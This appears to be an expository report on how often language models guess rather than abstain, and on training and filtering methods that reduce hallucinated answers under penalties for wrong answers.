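Some evidence suggests that, in late 2025, knowing which company had made a model would have helped predict how readily it guessed. Three successive Gemini models had a hallucination rate of 88%, while Claude models had the three lowest rates at launch. The contrast also appeared in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA test without a scoring rule, where Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro declined almost none.

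A model family's willingness to guess can change within a few months. In March 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16, which implies 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33, which implies 22. The newer model gave about one fewer correct answer and 18 fewer wrong ones. If the two models were otherwise similar, only about one in 19 of the answers the newer one withheld would have been right. Greater knowledge can't explain the higher score, because accuracy hardly changed. Google had changed when the model answers, whether or not it meant to.

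The rate for OpenAI's models fell and rose between releases. GPT-5 had a rate of 81%. GPT-5.1 scored above zero at launch with an accuracy of 39% or less, so its rate must have been below about 65%. (The Decoder gives 81% for GPT-5.1, but a positive score at that rate would have required an accuracy of at least 45%.) The rate then rose to 86% for GPT-5.5 and fell to 63% or lower for GPT-6 Astra. Grok's rate fell from 64% to 17% in about half a year.

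Part of the rise in Claude's hallucination rate comes from the formula, which divides wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't get right. Claude Opus 4.7's rate of 36% and net score of 26 imply about 46 correct and 20 wrong answers per 100 questions. A few months later, in the August standings on Jackson and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5 had an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37, which implies 24 wrong answers and a hallucination rate of 62%. If the number of wrong answers had stayed at 20, the rate would still have risen to about 50%. So roughly half of the increase reflects added knowledge, and the rest reflects four or five more wrong answers. Despite its higher hallucination rate, Claude Opus 5 also has the higher score at any penalty below about 3.5.

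The change from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.1 was closer to a simple increase in guessing. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy had risen from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. That is 1.8 more correct answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions. The two models therefore score the same at L = 1, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher at lower penalties and Claude Fable 5 does at higher ones. Two models that Anthropic offered at the same time also differed, with Claude Fable 5.1 attempting 93.4% of the questions and Claude Opus 5 attempting 87.8%.

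The releases suggest that a model's version predicts its willingness to guess better than its family does. Someone who chose Claude in 2025 for its caution and then upgraded without checking would have ended up with a model much more willing to guess.

### Model size and reasoning effort

Larger models don't reliably guess less. Among open models, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with size, but hallucination rate had no consistent link to size. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, had a better index than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Two models from the chipmaker Nvidia, with 9 and 49 billion parameters, also beat models of similar or greater size.

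Some of the lowest rates belong to very small models. The lowest in August 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that small can't have answered many questions correctly, so it presumably declined nearly everything. Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smallest model in its generation of Claude, is a more useful example. At launch it had far less knowledge than the leading models but guessed the least. Jackson and colleagues suggest such models may suit systems that can look things up, because a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can pass the question to a search tool.

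It may also be easier for small models to decline when they should. If a statute never appeared in a small model's training data, the model may have no candidate answer to a question about it, while a larger model may have learned only part of the statute and cite the wrong section. The larger model would then have a higher hallucination rate even if both applied the same threshold for answering. AA-Omniscience doesn't test this explanation.

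Many models also have a setting for how long they reason before answering. Near the top of the range, the setting makes little difference:

- At its maximum setting, Claude Opus 5 had an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37. One step lower, it had 60% and 35. The implied hallucination rates are 62% and 63%.
- Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy was 67% at its maximum setting and 66% one step lower.
- GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on its "high" setting and 43 on the higher "xhigh" setting.

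These gaps are close to the variation between repeated runs, and far smaller than the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comparing neighbouring settings can't rule out a larger effect at lower settings. But GPT-5 had a high hallucination rate on both its minimal and high settings, so extra reasoning didn't make it cautious.

### Self-knowledge or a stricter threshold

A model can have a low hallucination rate because it detects which of its answers are doubtful or because it refuses to answer unless its confidence is close to 100%. Two hypothetical models show how misleading the rate can be. Both are perfectly calibrated, and both would get 59 of 100 questions right if they answered everything.

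- Model A separates its answers well. It has 95% confidence in 60 of them and 5% in the other 40.
- Model B separates them poorly. It has 95% confidence in 20 and 50% in the other 80.

The table shows the average results at different thresholds.

| Model and threshold | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, threshold of 50% | 60 | 57 | 3 | 7% | 54 |
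| B, threshold of 75% | 20 | 19 | 1 | 1% | 18 |
| B, threshold of 40% | 100 | 59 | 41 | 100% | 18 |

Model B has both the lowest and the highest rate in the table, although its knowledge and confidence are the same in both rows. At the stricter threshold, its rate is better than Model A's, even though Model A is far better at separating its good answers from its bad ones. Model A has the better net score. But the cautious and bold versions of Model B have the same net score on average, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right adds nothing on average at L = 1.

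Gemini 4 Carbon must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong, because a strict threshold alone can't explain its results. It was right on about 93% of the questions it answered. If it had picked the questions to decline at random, it would have got about 93% of all the questions right by answering every one. That is hard to believe, because the most any model got right was 68% of all the questions, and that model answered about nine in ten.

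Claude Fable 5.1 may have recognised many doubtful answers and given them anyway, so its high rate doesn't support the opposite conclusion, that it is poor at recognising its own errors. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have given answers it recognised as doubtful, since Kalai and colleagues' consistency check caught many wrong answers that the model had not withheld on its own. To find out whether Claude Fable 5.1 did the same, an evaluator would need to measure its confidence separately or state several thresholds in the prompt, and AA-Omniscience does neither.

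At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. These subject rankings also use the net score, so a model may lead a subject because it knows more about it or because it declines more of the questions.

AA-Omniscience also gives every model the same prompt, and models can respond very differently to the same instruction, as they did when Zong and colleagues told them to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The AA-Omniscience prompt includes a similar instruction and asks for just the answer, which may affect some models more than others. The late-2025 contrast between Claude and Gemini also appeared on SimpleQA, under a different prompt. The evidence for the later reversal comes only from AA-Omniscience, so part of the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and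 Gemini 4 Carbon could come from how each responds to that prompt.

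## Training models to guess less, and applying the threshold outside them

A developer who wants a model to guess less can train it to abstain, or leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. A filter estimates the chance that each answer is right and withholds any answer whose estimate falls below the threshold. Both methods are meant to make answers more cautious, which stating a penalty in the prompt often fails to do.

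### How ordinary training affects guessing

Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train models to reason. The model attempts the same problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and each right answer earns 1 point. Wrong answers and abstentions earn 0, so L is 0, as in an accuracy benchmark. The algorithm that Mohamadi and colleagues used compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem, then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

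Suppose a model gets two of eight attempts right, gets five wrong and says "I don't know" once. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The abstention and the wrong answers all score below that average by the same amount, so training discourages them equally. If each wrong answer scored −1 instead, the average would be (2 − 5)/8 = −0.375. The abstention would then be above average, so training would encourage it, though less than the right answers.

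A small model trained with L = 0 on hard problems from MATH declined to answer only 0.08% of the time, although its prompt allowed it to. Mohamadi and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, a benchmark of unanswerable questions, as evidence that this kind of training can reduce abstention.

Preference training, which teaches a model to favour replies like those raters preferred, has a less direct effect. Moon compared four open models before and after this stage. On multiple-choice questions, overconfidence (the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy) rose by 0.093 on average, ranging from 0.064 to 0.135 across model families. Accuracy hardly changed, so nearly all the rise came from higher probabilities.

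Most of this was sharpening, which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing their order. For example, squaring the odds turns a 60–40 split into roughly 69–31. Temperature scaling can undo this by applying one correction to all of a model's probabilities. When Moon applied it, calibration error was about the same before and after preference training. AUROC changed by at most 0.016, so the models could still separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

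Higher overconfidence on multiple-choice questions didn't mean more guessing under a stated penalty. At L = 3, OLMo 3's score on short factual questions rose from −79 to −28 per 100 over the same training stage, and the share it declined rose from 48% to 70%. The other three models' scores rose by 12 to 16 points. Moon compared released versions and didn't run the preference training, so other differences between the versions could also have contributed.

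### Reinforced Hesitation

Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty into the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation:

1. The prompt allows the model to reply "I don't know".
2. The model makes eight attempts at each problem.
3. A program awards 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. A reply that the program can't read, perhaps because it ran past the length limit, costs 1.5L.
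4. The algorithm makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

L stays the same throughout a training run, so each penalty produces a separate model.

In their main experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 80,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the model has to work out which of five to seven islanders are knights. When trained with no penalty for wrong answers (L = 0), the model got about 84% of new puzzles right and about 15% wrong. They report that training with penalties from 1 to 10 reduced errors to below 2%, but their figures from repeated sampling imply about 3% at L = 1, which is still far below 15%.

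The models abstained mostly on the harder puzzles. With penalties from 1 to 5, they declined to answer 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones. At L = 10, more than 99% of the answers they gave were right.

At L = 20, the model learned to decline every puzzle. The model trained at L = 10 scored about 56 points per 100 puzzles when Mohamadi and colleagues marked it with a penalty of 20, so declining everything wasn't the best policy available. The training method makes this collapse hard to escape, because when all eight attempts are abstentions, they all earn 0 and none is better than the average. The L = 10 model nearly collapsed too. About a quarter of the way through training, it was declining 97% of the easier puzzles, but the rate was back to about 10% by the end.

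The model abstained on some puzzles because it ran out of tokens for reasoning. The prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if it couldn't finish within 4,000 tokens, and in 59% of a sample of 44 abstentions the model mentioned time or effort. When Mohamadi and colleagues let the L = 1 model try each declined puzzle again, up to 64 times in all, the share of puzzles it got right rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and the share it got wrong rose from about 3% to 7%. The model could therefore solve many of the puzzles it had declined, and the extra answers raise its score at any penalty below about 3.75.

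### Maths problems and medical questions

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on MATH and tested it on 2,538 problems from the two hardest levels. The table shows scores per 100 problems, calculated from the published rates.

| Training penalty L | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Score at that penalty | Score of the L = 0 model at that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88 | 88 |
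| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 81 | 77 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 74 | 66 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 56 | 31 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 35 | −26 |

The first reduction in errors cost very little. Training at L = 1 instead of 0 removed nearly half the errors and less than one right answer per 100 problems. Going from L = 5 to L = 10 removed another 2.5 errors but also 19 right answers, so it pays only if a mistake costs more than about 7.6 points. (Mohamadi and colleagues chose which version of each model to report using the same 2,538 problems, which probably flatters the results a little.)

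The researchers checked whether the other models abstained on the right problems by testing the L = 0 model on the problems each of them usually declined. It got only 34% right on the problems that the L = 1 model usually declined, compared with 88% overall. It got 75% right on those that the L = 10 model usually declined, which is still below the 91% chance of being right that makes an answer worth giving at L = 10.

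Medical questions depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and the same training led models to answer far fewer of them when wrong answers were penalised. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on MedMCQA's medical exam questions with L = 0, answered everything and got half right. At L = 5 it answered only 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right. It scored about 1.6 points per 100 questions, barely more than it would have scored by always abstaining. At L = 10 it declined more than 99% of the questions, which may have been close to the best it could do, since none of the medical models exceeded 87% accuracy on the questions they answered.

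Before penalty training, raising the penalty stated in the prompt from 1 to 5 changed the same model's abstention rate only from 6.6% to 5.9%. The later changes must therefore have come mainly from training.

### Why one model per penalty worked better

Keeping a separate model for every penalty is inconvenient, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on MATH with a penalty stated in each prompt, chosen at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. As the stated penalty rose from 0 to 10, the model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained with stated penalties.

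The figure 3.6 is the average of the five penalties. If a model ignores the number in its prompt, its average reward over the training run is

share right − 3.6 × share wrong,

so it can do fairly well by learning one level of caution that suits the average penalty. To do better, it has to discover that the number matters and change its behaviour accordingly.

The possible gain from that discovery was also small. Using the best separate model for each of the five penalties would average about 68 points per 100 problems, compared with about 65 for using the L = 2 model for all of them. Roughly three-quarters of that difference comes from L = 10, so at the other penalties, training gave the model little extra reward for using the number.

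Jiayun Wu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Wu and colleagues who split the decision into separate prompts, had a similar result in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They put the threshold t in the prompt and based the rewards on it, but Mohamadi and colleagues and Moon both report that the model's decisions did not adapt to t.

### Rewards for abstaining

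A developer can also keep the penalty for errors constant and vary the reward for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for an abstention. Answering has the higher expected score when p is above (1 + r)/2, which is the same threshold that a penalty of L = (1 + r)/(1 − r) sets.

The researchers trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B, on MedMCQA questions with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right, got wrong and declined.

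| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent L | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 1 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The same rewards suited one model much better than the other. Granite declined 7% of the questions at an equivalent penalty of 0.6 and all of them at 1.86, where Qwen still answered more than half.

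Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without severely reducing accuracy. At the highest reward, Qwen's accuracy fell from 65% to 48%, which is a large loss if errors are unpenalised. But its score at L = 1.86 rose from about 15 to 29 per 100 questions. At L = 1, the model trained with the matching reward scored 29, down from 38 before training, but a gap of that size could be due to chance on a test of about 100 questions.

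On MATH, reinforcement learning alone did not teach Granite to abstain at all, because the model produced almost no abstentions for the algorithm to reinforce. Before training, it had declined only 0.03% of the problems, so an abstention would have appeared in roughly one of every 400 groups of eight attempts.

To fix this, Jha and colleagues first trained the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. After reinforcement learning, it declined 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. The version without this step got 66% right and 34% wrong. The model trained to abstain therefore gave 31 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per 100 problems, which is worthwhile only at penalties above about 4. The two versions also trained with different abstention rewards, so the extra step may not explain the whole difference. Using "I don't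 know" only for questions the model had got wrong worked less well, perhaps because about 60% of the examples then taught abstention.

### Rewards for honest confidence

A developer can teach a model to state an accurate probability that its answer is right and apply the threshold afterwards, instead of teaching the model when to abstain. Damani and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* with a method called RLCR, which rewards correct answers and accurate confidence. The confidence reward is based on the Brier score, so the model scores best on average by stating its true chance of being right.

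Mohamadi and colleagues trained an RLCR model on MATH and compared it with their models trained separately for each penalty. At a penalty of L = 1, the two approaches scored about 80 and 81 points per 100 problems. At L = 10, the RLCR model scored 17 because it declined 55% of the problems, while the model trained at that penalty scored 35.

Part of the gap arose because the RLCR model withheld a large block of mostly correct answers when the cut-off rose from 83% to 91%. Its replies at 67% and 83% were almost the same. If it had kept the 83% cut-off at L = 10, it would have scored about 23. Adjusting its confidence to match its results on labelled problems might have closed about a third of the gap, but the model trained at L = 10 would still have been well ahead.

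### Applying the threshold outside the model

An external threshold requires no change to the model. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check and the threshold that Wang and colleagues applied to stated confidence are both filters of this kind. Moon's version adds recalibration:

1. A prompt that forbids abstaining gets an answer to the question.
2. A new chat shows the model the question and its answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. The confidence is the probability the model gives to "true", averaged over both orders of the two options.
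3. A recalibration map converts this number into an estimated chance of being right, using answers that a grader has already marked.
4. The program gives the answer if the estimate is above t and otherwise withholds it.

Moon recalibrated confidence with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting step function that never decreases as confidence rises. This function never ranks a less confident answer above a more confident one, so recalibration moves the cut-off without improving the ranking.

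At t = 0.75, applying the threshold to raw confidence gave the 12 small open models an average score of −40 per 100 questions. With recalibration, they scored about +5. The table compares the recalibrated threshold with the prompt line that offered "I abstain" as a reply, on the same 500 short factual questions. For each question, Moon fitted the recalibration map on other questions from the same set.

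| Threshold t | External: answered | External: accuracy on answered | External: score | "I abstain" line: answered | "I abstain" line: accuracy on answered | "I abstain" line: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% | +18 | 7% | 82% | +5 |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% | +5 | 9% | 84% | +3 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% | +1 | 8% | 81% | −5 |

The external threshold scored higher for all 12 models at t = 0.5. At 0.75 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. At 0.9 the external threshold just kept the average score above zero, because the models answered almost no questions.

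The gain at 0.5 probably comes from better coverage rather than better selection. Moon found no clear difference in accuracy between the answers chosen by the "I abstain" prompt and the same number chosen by confidence. Even the external threshold earned less than half of the roughly 47 points that perfect selection would have earned.

### When the questions change

Recalibration assumes that an answer with a given confidence is about as likely to be right on new questions as on the marked ones. Moon tested this by fitting the map on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applying it to PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. At t = 0.75, the program let through answers to 29% of the PopQA questions. Only about 52% of those answers were right, although the map had given each a more than 75% chance of being right. The score was about −26 per 100 questions, compared with +2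 for the "I abstain" line.

Moving the map from PopQA to TriviaQA was safer because it was too cautious rather than too bold. At t = 0.5 it scored about 28, compared with 8 for the "I abstain" line, and at t = 0.75 the two scores did not clearly differ. The two datasets differ in topic, difficulty and popularity, so Moon's test can't show which difference mattered most.

Using the same TriviaQA labels to choose a prompt, rather than to fit a map, wasn't reliable either. At t = 0.75, this method usually picked the "I abstain" line, which did better on PopQA than the transferred map. At t = 0.5, it usually picked the original scoring rule, which scored about −12 on PopQA, compared with about −2 for the map.

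Mohamadi and colleagues trained medical models to abstain, and the abstention still worked on a different dataset. A model trained at L = 5 on short MedMCQA questions was right on 86% of the answers it gave to the much longer case descriptions in MedQA, almost the same as on MedMCQA. But this was an easier test than moving from TriviaQA to PopQA, because the medical model's accuracy without abstention was similar on both medical sets, at 50% and 52%. A recalibration map might therefore have worked on MedQA too.

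### Fine-tuning a model to follow the stated threshold

Moon also tried to train the external rule into the released version of OLMo 3 7B. The training examples used 2,276 TriviaQA questions, each with four prompts: one with no rule, one that forbade abstaining, and two that stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. When the prompt stated a threshold, the model learned to give its answer if its recalibrated confidence was above the threshold and to say "I don't know" otherwise. Moon later trained another version with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

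The table shows the share of 1,000 test questions each version answered, and what an external threshold would have let through.

| Threshold in the prompt | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds | External threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |

The version trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, when it should have answered more. Only 3% of its training examples at 0.9 called for an answer, so in effect it learned one threshold and one instruction not to answer. Training on four thresholds corrected the order and produced sensible coverage at values the model hadn't seen, such as 0.6. The four-threshold version still failed the test Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions didn't match the external rule at each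 new threshold better than at neighbouring ones. It also had 50% more training examples, and Moon trained it only once, so the extra thresholds may not account for all of the improvement.

Both versions answered far more questions when the prompt's wording changed. At t = 0.75, adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt raised the share of questions answered from 1% to about 94% for the version trained on two thresholds, and from about 6% to 93% for the version trained on four. The same line had raised it from 38% to 97% in the original model, so training failed to remove a weakness that was already there.

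The version trained on two thresholds may not have learned much about its own knowledge. It chose which questions to answer no better than a rule based on how often other models got them right, so Moon concludes that the model had learned which questions are generally difficult.

Training OLMo 3 to state its confidence also worked poorly. Two of the three trained versions gave 29% for nearly every answer, so a threshold on that confidence could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. In a single run on Qwen2.5-7B, however, both kinds of training worked better. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training, the version trained on two thresholds scored about +9 per 100 questions, up from −5, and applying the threshold to the newly trained confidence scored +7. Fine-tuning may therefore be able to teach a model to follow a threshold, despite Moon's failures on OLMo 3.

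### Better answers or better abstention

Training for abstention usually changes a model's answers as well as its decisions to withhold them, so a lower error rate doesn't prove that it abstains better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two effects. They compare methods at the same coverage c and split the error rate among the answered questions as follows:

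error rate = r₀/c − G_ans − G_dis × (1 − c)/c.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G_ans, the answering gain, is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis, the distinguishing ability, is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 30 of its answers, 24 of them wrong. That leaves 16 errors among 70 answers, an error rate of 23%. Now suppose a trained model also declines 30 questions, including 24 that the original would have got wrong, but corrects 5 of the remaining errors. Its error rate is 11/70, or 16%. The trained model looks better at abstaining than the filter, although both are equally good at identifying the questions the original model would get wrong.

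Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern with TruthRL, a training method that uses rewards of +1, 0 and −1, equivalent to Reinforced Hesitation at L = 1. They tested it on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL's models declined were ones the original models would have got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a filter based on token probabilities and 84.6% for one based on semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average answering gain of 5.1 percentage points.

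This suggests a simple alternative of training the model only for accuracy and then filtering its answers. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. They compared it with TruthRL and two other ways of training models to abstain. R-Tuning teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong, and UCPO adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. The table shows average error rates among answered questions, with coverage matched in each row.

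| Abstention training method | Trained to abstain | Original model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A probe on the original model beat R-Tuning and UCPO. It beat TruthRL only when the model was also trained for accuracy, and then only narrowly. Against three versions of TruthRL with different abstention rewards, the accuracy-trained model with a probe had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. That lead came from Qwen3-8B, where the difference was about 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was slightly better on average.

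The filter's clearer advantage is control over coverage, since moving its cut-off is enough to change how many questions are answered. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the equivalent penalty from 1/3 to 3, yet coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. A lower reward for abstaining didn't always make a model answer more.

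Coverage changed more in other training runs. Mohamadi and colleagues' medical models went from answering 54% of the questions to 7% as the training penalty rose from 1 to 5, and Jha and colleagues' Granite model went from declining no questions to declining all of them. Training can therefore change coverage a great deal, but it is hard to predict by how much before the run.

Training a model to be more accurate can also weaken the signals a filter uses. Such training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points, but for Llama 3.1 8B it often made token probabilities and semantic entropy considerably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Fitting a new probe after training largely avoided this problem.

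The results of Zhang and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Mohamadi and colleagues, whose separately trained models did better than a threshold applied to stated confidence, most clearly at L = 10. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Mohamadi and colleagues used maths problems and confidence that the model stated in words, while Zhang and colleagues used factual questions and stronger ways of estimating confidence.

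Matching coverage also gives the filter an advantage it won't have in use. Zhang and colleagues set the cut-off so that the filter answered as many questions as the trained model did. That requires a good ranking but not accurate probabilities. Someone applying a penalty of 10 must find the confidence level at which an answer has a 91% chance of being right. Moon's move from TriviaQA to PopQA shows how badly this can go wrong. None of these experiments compares a strong, recalibrated filter with separately trained models at a high penalty.

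### Costs and data

Reinforced Hesitation needs questions with answers that a program can check, and a separate training run for each penalty. The medical models used 25,600 training questions and took between 21.5 and 33 hours per penalty on a single graphics processor. The five penalties took 138 hours in total, plus 11.5 for a shared first stage. That is little computing time, but these models have only 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones would need much more. Once trained, the model decides whether to answer as part of its normal reply, so abstaining adds no extra step.

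An external threshold needs far fewer labels. For OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, a map fitted on 100 marked answers scored about −4 per 100 questions, one fitted on 200 scored +2, and one fitted on all 2,540 scored +4. However, the threshold requires extra computation for every question. The model has to write an answer even if the program then withholds it, and in Moon's method it must also assess each answer. Semantic entropy takes more computation because it needs several complete answers. A probe adds very little, but it needs access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give to users of commercial models.

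An organisation with several separately trained models can use them in sequence. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each MATH problem to the L = 10 model and, whenever a model declined, passed the problem to the model with the next lower penalty. The sequence got 90% of the problems right, close to the 91% from a majority vote over 16 replies, and used an average of 1.58 replies per problem. But it got 10% wrong, because the L = 0 model at the end answers almost everything. Without that model, the sequence got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong. The L = 1 model alone got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong, so the sequence added very little to it.

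### Questions that have no answer

The training and filtering above assume that every question has a correct answer, but some real questions rest on a false premise or ask for something nobody could know. In principle, the threshold rule covers these questions, because the chance of a correct answer is zero and the model should decline at any penalty. However, the usual confidence estimates may not be low for them.

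In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) argues for two separate scores, one for whether the question can be answered and one for whether the answer is correct. Wagner tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Classifiers based on the models' answer probabilities separated the two kinds of question poorly, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, while classifiers based on internal activations reached 0.97 to 0.99.

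Much of that success came from the benchmark. Its unanswerable questions use different vocabulary from its answerable ones, and a simple classifier that saw only the words in the question reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some of which contain false assumptions. The word-based classifier reached only 0.59 on CREPE. Activations gave 0.69 to 0.73, while answer probabilities gave 0.50 to 0.58, close to chance. The models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones.

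Telling a model to check the premise made it object to sound premises too, in 57% of cases. Giving the instruction only when the model's activations suggested a false premise tripled the share of objections that were justified.

Wagner also compared filters with a 15% limit on answering unanswerable questions and a 50% limit on giving wrong answers to answerable ones. For the model with 8 billion parameters, a filter with a threshold on each score met both limits and kept 75% of the correct answers, while a single confidence threshold kept 31%. A classifier that combined the two scores kept more, at 81%, so the reason to use separate thresholds is to be able to limit each kind of mistake.

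The limit of 50% for wrong answers is very loose, and Wagner chose it for models that got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right. At L = 3, a filter would need three right answers for every wrong one to match a model that never answers. A separate score for answerability can remove questions that nobody should answer, but it can't make up for a weak model's errors on the rest.
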